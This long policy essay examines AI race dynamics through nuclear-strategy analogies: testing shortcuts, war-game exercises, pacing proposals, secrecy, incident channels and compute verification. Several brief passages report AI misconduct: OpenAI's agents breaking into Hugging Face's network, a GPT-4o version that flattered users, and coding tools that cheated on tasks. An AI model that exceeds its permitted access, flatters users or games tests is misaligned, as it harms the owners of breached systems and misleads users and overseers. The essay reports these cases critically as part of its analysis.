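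The April 2025 report is stronger evidence that OpenAI spent less time on testing than that Google's progress was the reason. The timing is consistent with that reason, since the report came less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI. But the report described a change that people inside OpenAI had already noticed, and some of it may have happened while OpenAI was still ahead.

The GPT-6.1 case is clearer because the press reported both the planned launch date and the findings that changed the plan. It shows that test results can delay a launch during intense competition. One case cannot show how often this happens, and a company has more reason to publicise holding a model back than skipping a test.

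### Playing out the race in exercises

Simulation exercises let researchers watch people make the kinds of decisions that companies and governments normally keep private. In the Intelligence Rising games, teams played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies in a race to very advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*.

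Each game had four teams, usually two governments and two companies. In every turn, a team could take two policy actions and divide its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others had chosen. It could also keep its actions secret after the turn. The teams had budgets and stocks of military, cyber and diplomatic power. A facilitator decided the results of their actions, and a dice roll often determined whether the final AI system was safe. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance.

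In the game, companies close to the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. They then rushed resources into the missing safety research while preparing to deploy. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the game's developers as saying that firms emphasised safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing.

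In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. Governments often tried to negotiate in the last turns, but they had so little time that they usually failed to agree on terms. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. The best outcomes followed when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

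These results can help identify ways an agreement could fail, but they are weak evidence of how likely each one is. The three facilitators had helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Many players came from groups already worried about AI risk, and those who cut safety in the last turn did not have to face real customers, regulators or bereaved families.

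RAND has run a larger series of exercises on crises involving AGI. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who prepare advice for the president. By the time the first report appeared, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. Girven, who described the project for RAND, says the two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people a session.

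*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted direct government support. They had to judge whether either technical claim was credible and recommend what the president should do.

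Participants disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

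A warning of up to a year was enough to make some participants want to skip normal procedures. This supports part of the crisis-stability argument, since believing that being first was an advantage and that time was short went together with a willingness to take risks. But the exercise concerned a government's response, and nobody had to decide whether a company should shorten its tests. People who already favoured a tough policy towards China may also have been more inclined to believe that time was short.

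Both sets of exercises put every group into a race, so neither can show what the same people would have done without a rival. In a better test, only some groups would learn that a competitor was about to launch, and all groups would set a testing schedule for the same model. If the groups that got the news chose shorter tests, the news would be the likely cause, at least among people playing a game.

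### Agreements to allow more time

Several proposals made in 2026 would give developers and governments more time to decide. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers included senior executives and wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate halt.

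OpenAI supported the letter. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman had been a leading advocate of fast development, but Axios reported that the Hugging Face break-in had shaken him and forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said that society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

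Preparing the tools early makes sense in Schelling's terms. Before the lights go out, two watchmen can more easily agree to be slower to shoot. A promise to demand good evidence of safety has the same weakness as a promise to be slow to launch missiles, because outsiders cannot see how a company will judge the evidence when the time comes. They could more easily check whether a company had kept to a fixed waiting period, if they knew when it began.

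In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a waiting period. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also proposed that American law should require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

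A 90-day wait would be longer than the median lead among top models, which is about seven weeks. A company that waited alone would therefore often lose first place, but if all companies waited equally, their order would stay the same. This is why a rule that binds every company could work where a voluntary one would not. At today's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the wait would mean a modest loss of about 3.5 points of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, the loss would be 35 points, so companies would have the strongest motive to evade the rule when it was most valuable.

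American law would not bind Chinese developers. Epoch found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average and never less than four, so American companies could have waited 90 days once and stayed ahead. They could not have done so for every generation. If each wait delayed them by 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait at all, a seven-month lead would be gone by the third. Schelling saw the same difficulty with three or more armed players. Any two can still gain by becoming less jumpy towards each other, but each has less to gain if it must also guard against someone outside the agreement.

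The rule would also have to cover unreleased models, because the risk Amodei wants to limit begins when a company uses a model internally. A regulator could not tell from public launch dates when internal use began. The evaluators Amodei wants inside the laboratories might be able to, if they could see the company's research systems as well as its finished models.

Competing companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers would have to show an agreement, since executives can take the same public position without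 one. Even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers cautious about meetings on release dates.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. OpenAI has said it will develop shared standards with other frontier laboratories "with or without government support". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption might let large companies restrict output or shut out smaller ones while claiming to protect the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

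Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a law do not have to agree with one another. It would not resolve Sacks's objection, since a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a new one can. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rule only to models above a high capability threshold, which few small companies can reach.

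Companies can also reduce the pressure without agreeing on when to launch. Schelling's players could gain by paying for each other's alarms, and a company that invents a faster test for deception could give it to its competitors. The competitors could then learn more from a week of testing, but they could also learn the same amount in three days and launch early.

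## Commercial secrecy: what rivals can and cannot see

Nuclear strategists could calculate first-strike incentives because each superpower knew roughly what weapons the other had and expected to notice any preparations to use them. AI companies and governments know far less about one another's unreleased models.

### How nuclear rivals learned to count each other's weapons

The superpowers took decades to gain this knowledge. British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the American monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence.

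Missiles were harder to detect than fallout from nuclear tests. In 1958 American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". After the first spy satellites sent back photographs, an intelligence estimate in September 1961 put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably lower. Later in the decade American analysts underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

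In the arms-control agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. Satellite images showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators of the 1979 SALT II treaty therefore agreed on counting rules. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, regardless of how many it actually carried.

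Inspectors later checked some of what satellites could not see. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, Russia and the United States could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. Countries can learn little about a rival's intentions from even a good count of its weapons. They can watch China test its missiles, but the same paper describes continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces.

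### What AI companies advertise and what they hide

A company that wants customers has to tell them what its models can do, so it publishes benchmark scores and demonstrations. If it sells shares, it must also disclose revenue and spending, as Anthropic did in its November filing. Chinese companies that release open-weight models reveal more, because rivals can study the models directly.

Companies say much less about how they train their models, which models they have finished but not released, and what those models do inside the company. The political scientist Sarah Kreps observes (in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues) that progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have nothing like a missile to count.

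Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how late and incomplete public evidence can be. An internal Claude model found the refutation on 16 October 2026, but outsiders learned of it only when the company published it later that month. A rival could then infer that Anthropic had a model this capable by 16 October. The rival could not tell when the model had reached that level, since the model might have solved the problem in September if someone had asked.

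In that case the delay was short because mathematicians and companies compete for credit. OpenAI and Anthropic were less open about the cryptographic flaws they announced in December, and did not even say when they had found them. A developer has still less reason to publicise a model that has become much better at designing its successor. Competitors would learn what was possible, and in the worst case a foreign government would learn what to sabotage. Outsiders are therefore least likely to hear about the ability that matters most to theories of an AI race.

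Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities weeks before releasing the model. The warning gave competitors and governments some notice, but OpenAI chose when to give it and how much to say.

### Leaks, new employers and spies

Journalists reveal some of what companies keep secret, as when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests. Competitors learned from the Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI had abandoned an October launch. Google or Anthropic could conclude that they had a little more time than they had thought.

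Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but will still remember which experiments failed, and that alone can save the new employer months of work. This knowledge soon goes out of date, though, because someone who left in June can't describe a model that finished training in September.

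Spies can get more recent information. A US indictment in March 2024 accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, the copying began in May 2022, and Google discovered most of it only around the end of 2023.

The two countries probably do not see each other's AI work equally well. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax" and expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate, because Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. The United States learns much from the models that Chinese companies give away. American analysts may therefore know a lot about finished Chinese models but little about unfinished ones, while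 Chinese intelligence may know something about both finished and unfinished American models.

### When secrecy provokes an attack and when it prevents one

A government that cannot see a rival's project gets no warning and may assume the worst, as American analysts did in 1958. But it also has nothing specific to react to, so it cannot preempt a training run it does not know about.

An earlier example shows when each effect is stronger. If an attack on a rival's project had an even chance of success and carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, attacking made sense when the project had more than a 36 percent chance of leading to domination. Suppose a government could look inside the project and revise its estimate of that chance up or down.

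| Estimate before looking | Estimate after looking | If the project stays secret | If the project is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 60 percent in one case out of four, otherwise about 7 percent | It never attacks | It attacks in one case out of four |
| 40 percent | 70 percent in half of cases, otherwise 10 percent | It always attacks | It attacks in half of cases |

Secrecy preserves peace while governments are relaxed about a rival's AI, because it hides evidence that would alarm them. Once they are suspicious, it undermines peace by keeping them from seeing evidence that would reassure them. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the same for any threshold between the two starting estimates.

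If Mazarr's impression of early 2026 still holds and neither government expects a sudden defeat, both are in the first row. A surprise could move them to the second. An official who learns that a rival has had a powerful model for months without anyone noticing will reasonably ask what else is hidden, and may raise the estimate even for projects with no news. The Modern War Institute expects a similar pair of effects from lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance. That uncertainty could drive arms racing and more aggressive spying, or make leaders less willing to strike first because they can't be sure of the result.

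The effect of secrecy between companies depends on whether they are trying to cooperate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an unregulated race was safer when competitors did not know one another's skill. But a company that has agreed to slow down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too, and benchmark scores published on launch day come too late to help with that.

### Arnold's objection to AI deterrence

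Secrecy is an especially serious problem for MAIM, because a government has to see a dangerous project before sabotaging it. Arnold expects two kinds of error. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare an attack, even though China was only building a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence unopposed.

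He gives several reasons why better spying might not be enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from new algorithms and better use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A rapid advance might also be over before analysts had interpreted the evidence. In the United States alone, they would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories.

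Spying can also make matters worse. A spy with enough access to judge whether a model is dangerous can probably steal the methods used to build it, so the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft. Under MAIM, a state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind. Khrushchev did the opposite when he exaggerated his missile force to frighten the United States.

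Arnold fears these doubts could set off the kind of spiral Schelling studied, in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, and so considers attacking first.

MAIM's defenders can partly answer Arnold. The lax security that worries him also makes spying easier, and if the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, analysts would have time to correct a mistake. The R1 episode is also less alarming than Arnold suggests. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so American researchers could examine it within days, and Chinese models stayed at least four months behind the best American ones on Epoch's index.

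This answer works better for Chinese spies watching American companies than for Americans watching Chinese ones. It also depends on poor security. If American laboratories protected themselves against theft, as many of MAIM's supporters and critics would like, China would lose much of its ability to tell an ordinary product from a bid for dominance. Arnold does not reject MAIM, but he wants governments to watch more kinds of evidence, including talent, energy use and algorithms, and to agree on clearer thresholds for action.

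### Would faster progress bring clarity?

Kreps interprets the same uncertainty through the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours because they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody knows how close a rival is or what it plans. She therefore reaches the unusual conclusion that moving through this period quickly and fairly openly would be safer, because rivals would have fewer years in which to misjudge each other.

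She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect an economy, which could help them notice dangers in their own plans. If rivals used compatible simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She accepts that such systems could make errors or reinforce a government's existing mistakes, so she wants armed forces to test them and prepare for failures.

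If the ambiguous period carries a 2 percent chance of war each year, the total chance is 18 percent over ten years and 8 percent over four. Acceleration that shortens the period from ten years to four would therefore avoid 10 percentage points of risk. If the faster race raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, that benefit would disappear. Any accidents caused by hurried testing would add to the risk.

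The calculation also assumes that danger builds up with time. If the danger comes mainly from particular events, such as each unexpected advance by a rival, fitting the same advances into four years would not reduce it, and governments would have less time after each one to find out what had happened.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself the problem. He notes that companies shortened their testing, and he thinks they had not simply become more efficient at it, because they kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. His examples are a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it, and coding tools that cheated on programming tasks. The same habits would be more dangerous in a system used for national security.

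Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. She recognises that a state could fall behind if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Her editors ask whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely, and evidence from 2026 suggests that it does for the most valuable internal work. Fast progress in secret would combine the ambiguity Kreps describes with the haste Brundage describes.

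The arrival of AGI probably would not end the ambiguity either. The Modern War Institute expects people to recognise superintelligence gradually, after much disagreement, because no single event would reveal it the way an explosion revealed the atomic bomb. A government could still be debating whether its rival had achieved superintelligence after the rival had done so. The stronger part of Kreps's argument is the case for openness, which does not require anyone to develop AI faster.

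### What developers must report

Two laws now require frontier developers to disclose more than they might choose to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, with further duties for the most powerful ones.

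| Law | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Its safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model | The public |
| California | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life | The Office of Emergency Services or, in urgent cases, another suitable authority |
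| EU | Notice that a model has passed the threshold for systemic risk, or will do so, within two weeks | The European Commission |
| EU | Serious incidents and, on request, technical documents about training and testing | The Commission's AI Office |

Both laws cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which is 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU. These thresholds work somewhat like the counting rules of SALT II, since regulators cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is and so count something simpler. A very capable model may fall below the threshold if its training used relatively little computation.

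A competitor can learn from the public reports which dangers a developer tested for, roughly what it found, and what findings would make it delay a launch. A company that knows its rival will stop at a certain danger level has less reason to fear a reckless release. But the report on a new model may not appear until launch day, which gives rivals no warning, and the developer can remove trade secrets from the public version.

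The confidential reports cover what rivals would most like to know. California's summaries of internal use could show a state official that a company was already using a dangerous model the public had not heard of. A notice to the Commission could reveal a large model while it was still in training. Competitors learn nothing from either unless somebody leaks it, and the laws protect confidential information. But foreign intelligence services can now target the offices in Sacramento and Brussels that receive these reports, as well as the laboratories. The European rules also apply to Chinese models on the EU market, but Washington learns nothing through either law about a model that a Chinese company uses only in China.

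### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the presidents met, American officials announced plans for a line on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) briefly lists the understandings that followed, including an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", but does not define an incident. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

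Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that the countries were still setting up the dialogue on 10 November, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it at a dinner in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would teach each government how the other looks for danger. It would not have to include any particular model's results, so it might improve both countries' tests without showing either how far ahead the other was.

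Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them avoid accidental escalation. She does not count them as arms control because they would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. As confidence-building measures, they could succeed even if both countries kept racing.

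If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese network instead of Hugging Face's, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Washington could have used the channel to explain promptly that nobody had ordered the break-in, but that would also have revealed that an American company had agents capable of it. Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident.

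Cold War governments had an easier task when they agreed on such notices. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests. Each government controlled its own missiles and knew when it would fire one. The American government, however, may not know what a private company's agents have done until the company discovers and reports it. California law gives a developer up to 15 days after the discovery to report it, unless lives are in imminent danger. The report goes to a state emergency office, which would still have to alert Washington before anyone could call Beijing.

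## Dual-use compute: hard to count, hard to tell apart, hard to target

Kent could estimate who would gain from a nuclear first strike partly because satellites could count the missiles in silos, missiles had no civilian use, and most stood well away from cities. A large AI data centre is also easy to see, but its capability depends on software as well as chips, its purpose can change overnight, and its customers may include hospitals and banks in several countries.

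Missiles became much easier to identify once the superpowers deployed them differently from space rockets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, write that in the 1960s the superpowers at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s military planners had moved their missiles into hardened silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled launchers above ground to lift heavier loads. Neither was trying to help foreign analysts tell the two apart.

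### Finding and counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to be unable to find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

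Satellites can find the largest data centres, but they become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. An earlier estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres of all kinds worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Governments could also count chips as they leave the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But a count at the factory would miss the millions of chips that have already shipped. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them.

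Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies presumably know more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, a small share of the total but enough to fill a very large data centre.

### Why the same chips do more each year

Even an exact count would soon go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' capabilities, training compute and release dates to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Its central estimate is about sixfold a year, though other assumptions give results ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year,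 with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. How soon 10,000 chips could do the same work depends heavily on how quickly training efficiency improves. A site with 10,000 chips is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
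|---|---|
| Twofold | 40 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months |

The danger may grow more slowly than this. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold improvement in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, some of which other models generate. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so a small hidden site might miss part of the gain. In one experiment, replacing an older model design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a small run and 26 in a run thirty times larger.

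Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one company would need a million chips to match what another could do with about 16,000. The study covers only models that do not reason at length, so the gap among the newest systems may be different.

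Running models has become more efficient too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

A missile's power could also change when its owner improved its accuracy or added warheads, but the owner had to test the new version in flight, where the other side could watch. An AI developer can test a better training method inside an existing building without changing anything on the outside.

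### Jervis on attack and defence

How the chips are used matters as much for crisis stability as how many there are. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when states that only want to keep what they have can protect themselves without frightening one another. He argued that it depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

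A line of forts reassures neighbours because it cannot cross a border. If all defences were this easy to recognise, peaceful states could identify one another, and neighbours would have time to respond when a state began buying offensive weapons. States could also agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

Jervis applied the idea to nuclear forces. A land-based missile can either retaliate against cities or destroy the enemy's missiles before they are launched, so its owner's intentions are hard to read. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines, so each side could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A government that wanted to show restraint could avoid developing anti-submarine weapons.

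| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states may strike first | States alarm one another, but both can be reasonably secure |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning | Doubly stable |

Compute belongs in the top row. If Fearon is right that AI will not defeat well-hidden nuclear forces, the nuclear powers are in the right-hand column of that row, where Jervis thought most periods of history belonged, and a rival's data centres would be worrying but tolerable. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm an enemy, they are in the left-hand column, and a government would have much more reason to fear a data centre whose purpose it did not know.

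Knowing that a data centre does military work is not enough to show whether that work is for attack or defence, which is the distinction Jervis draws. An army could use a model that finds weaknesses in software to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's.

### Why inspection is difficult

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. In their account, the effect depends on how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply built in.

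Inspectors could enter nuclear power plants because they learned little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspection would have to be intrusive and would expose too much. To check what a model was for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and armies about exposing weaknesses.

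A data centre's use can also change faster than an inspector can return. A cluster might be used to answer customers' questions this week, train a new model next week, and then plan military supply routes. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to let armies convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months, because the change is mostly in software and data. Jervis's advance warning depends on weapons taking a long time to build, but once a civilian data centre is running, most of that time has already passed.

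This argument is strongest for rules about what a model may do. Rules about how many chips a country may have, or how large a training run it may carry out, require less intrusive checks. For example, inspectors could measure a building's power supply without learning much about the model inside it.

### A rival's new one-gigawatt data centre

Suppose satellite pictures show that a rival has finished a data centre with a 1,000-megawatt power supply. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could hold about a million. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be much lower if the owner has not yet bought enough chips.

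An analyst could then estimate the largest model the site might train. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site would pass California's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about three days. This estimate covers only what the site could do, since the same pictures are consistent with several uses.

| Possible use | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
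| Selling AI services | Many customers and heavy traffic on outside networks |
| Training a frontier model | Weeks at nearly full power with little outside traffic |
| Running AI agents for the owner's research | Heavy use without matching sales |
| Military work | Defence contracts, military staff or an isolated network |
| Waiting for chips | Power use far below the site's capacity |

Even this further evidence would leave doubt, because a bank might insist on an isolated network, and a company might train a model at night and serve customers by day. An observer who knew the exact number of chips would still not know how well the developer used them.

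Jervis observed that states worry more about a rival's new transport links if the links have no commercial value. The same test helps with computing sites. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that a rival's AI programme will lead to domination. It thinks a programme that leads to domination would have a 90 percent chance of producing a given site, and an ordinary AI industry would have an 80 percent chance. Seeing the site should raise its estimate only to 22 percent.

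If the rival has few AI customers, an ordinary industry might have only a 30 percent chance of building the site. The government's estimate should then rise to 43 percent, above the 36 percent at which attacking began to make sense in the earlier example. The same building could therefore be a reason to attack one country but not another. A government could help calm its rivals by showing that the site had real customers.

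### Attacking a shared data centre

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres show that having civilian customers does not always protect a building from attack. Drones struck sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, early in the Iran war. In September, Amazon said it could not restore one of its three data-hosting zones in the Emirates, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

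Other customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). A frontier developer with copies of its weights elsewhere could do the same if it found enough spare chips. An attack on a shared site might therefore do more lasting harm to a small business without backups than to the AI project it was meant to stop. Mueller considers the American AI industry hard to attack effectively because it is large and diverse.

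The strikes are weak evidence about a future AI crisis. Iran was already at war, and the reports do not describe an attempt to stop a rival's frontier model. A nuclear power considering a peacetime attack on another nuclear power would also have more to lose.

The earlier calculation, in which rough equality was worth 100 to the attacker and domination by the rival 0, can include harm to civilians and third countries. Let k be what the attacker loses through damage to bystanders, for example because allies desert it or its own companies used the site. The critical risk becomes

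q* = (2w + k/100) / (s + w − sw)

where w is the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war and s is the chance that it ends the threat if there is no war. With w at 10 percent, s at 50 percent and k at 0, the critical risk is 36 percent, as before. If k is 10, it rises to 55 percent. If the damage to bystanders also doubles the risk of war, it rises to 83 percent.

A government that saw a 50 percent chance of domination would hold back if it knew about these consequences. If it overlooked them, it would attack and might find itself in a much larger war. Civilian use therefore restrains only an attacker who knows about it. Outsiders knew what a missile silo held, but they may not know whose records a cloud company keeps in a particular building.

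Shared use could also tempt a government to deter attacks by keeping its most important AI work in buildings that serve the public. This might prevent some attacks, but it would make military work harder to recognise and endanger more civilians if deterrence failed. Since the strikes, the Emirates have also considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja had expected the size and heat of frontier data centres to make that difficult.

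### What verification could establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. In the example, the rival would first have to declare how many chips it had and what it was doing with them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for checking such claims and found three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that known ones are used within the rules.

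| Measure | What it could establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | How many new chips exist and where they go | The location of many chips already sold, and theft on the way |
| Satellite pictures and power records | The location of large data centres | Small sites and deliberate concealment |
| Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic | Whether a site's activity fits its declaration | Whether outside measurements work for every chip that lacks built-in security |
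| Repeating part of a declared training run, or checking a cryptographic record of it | Whether the declared run took place as described | Work on chips that nobody declared |
| Cutting the power | That the chips at the site are idle | Whether anyone could accept the loss of civilian services |

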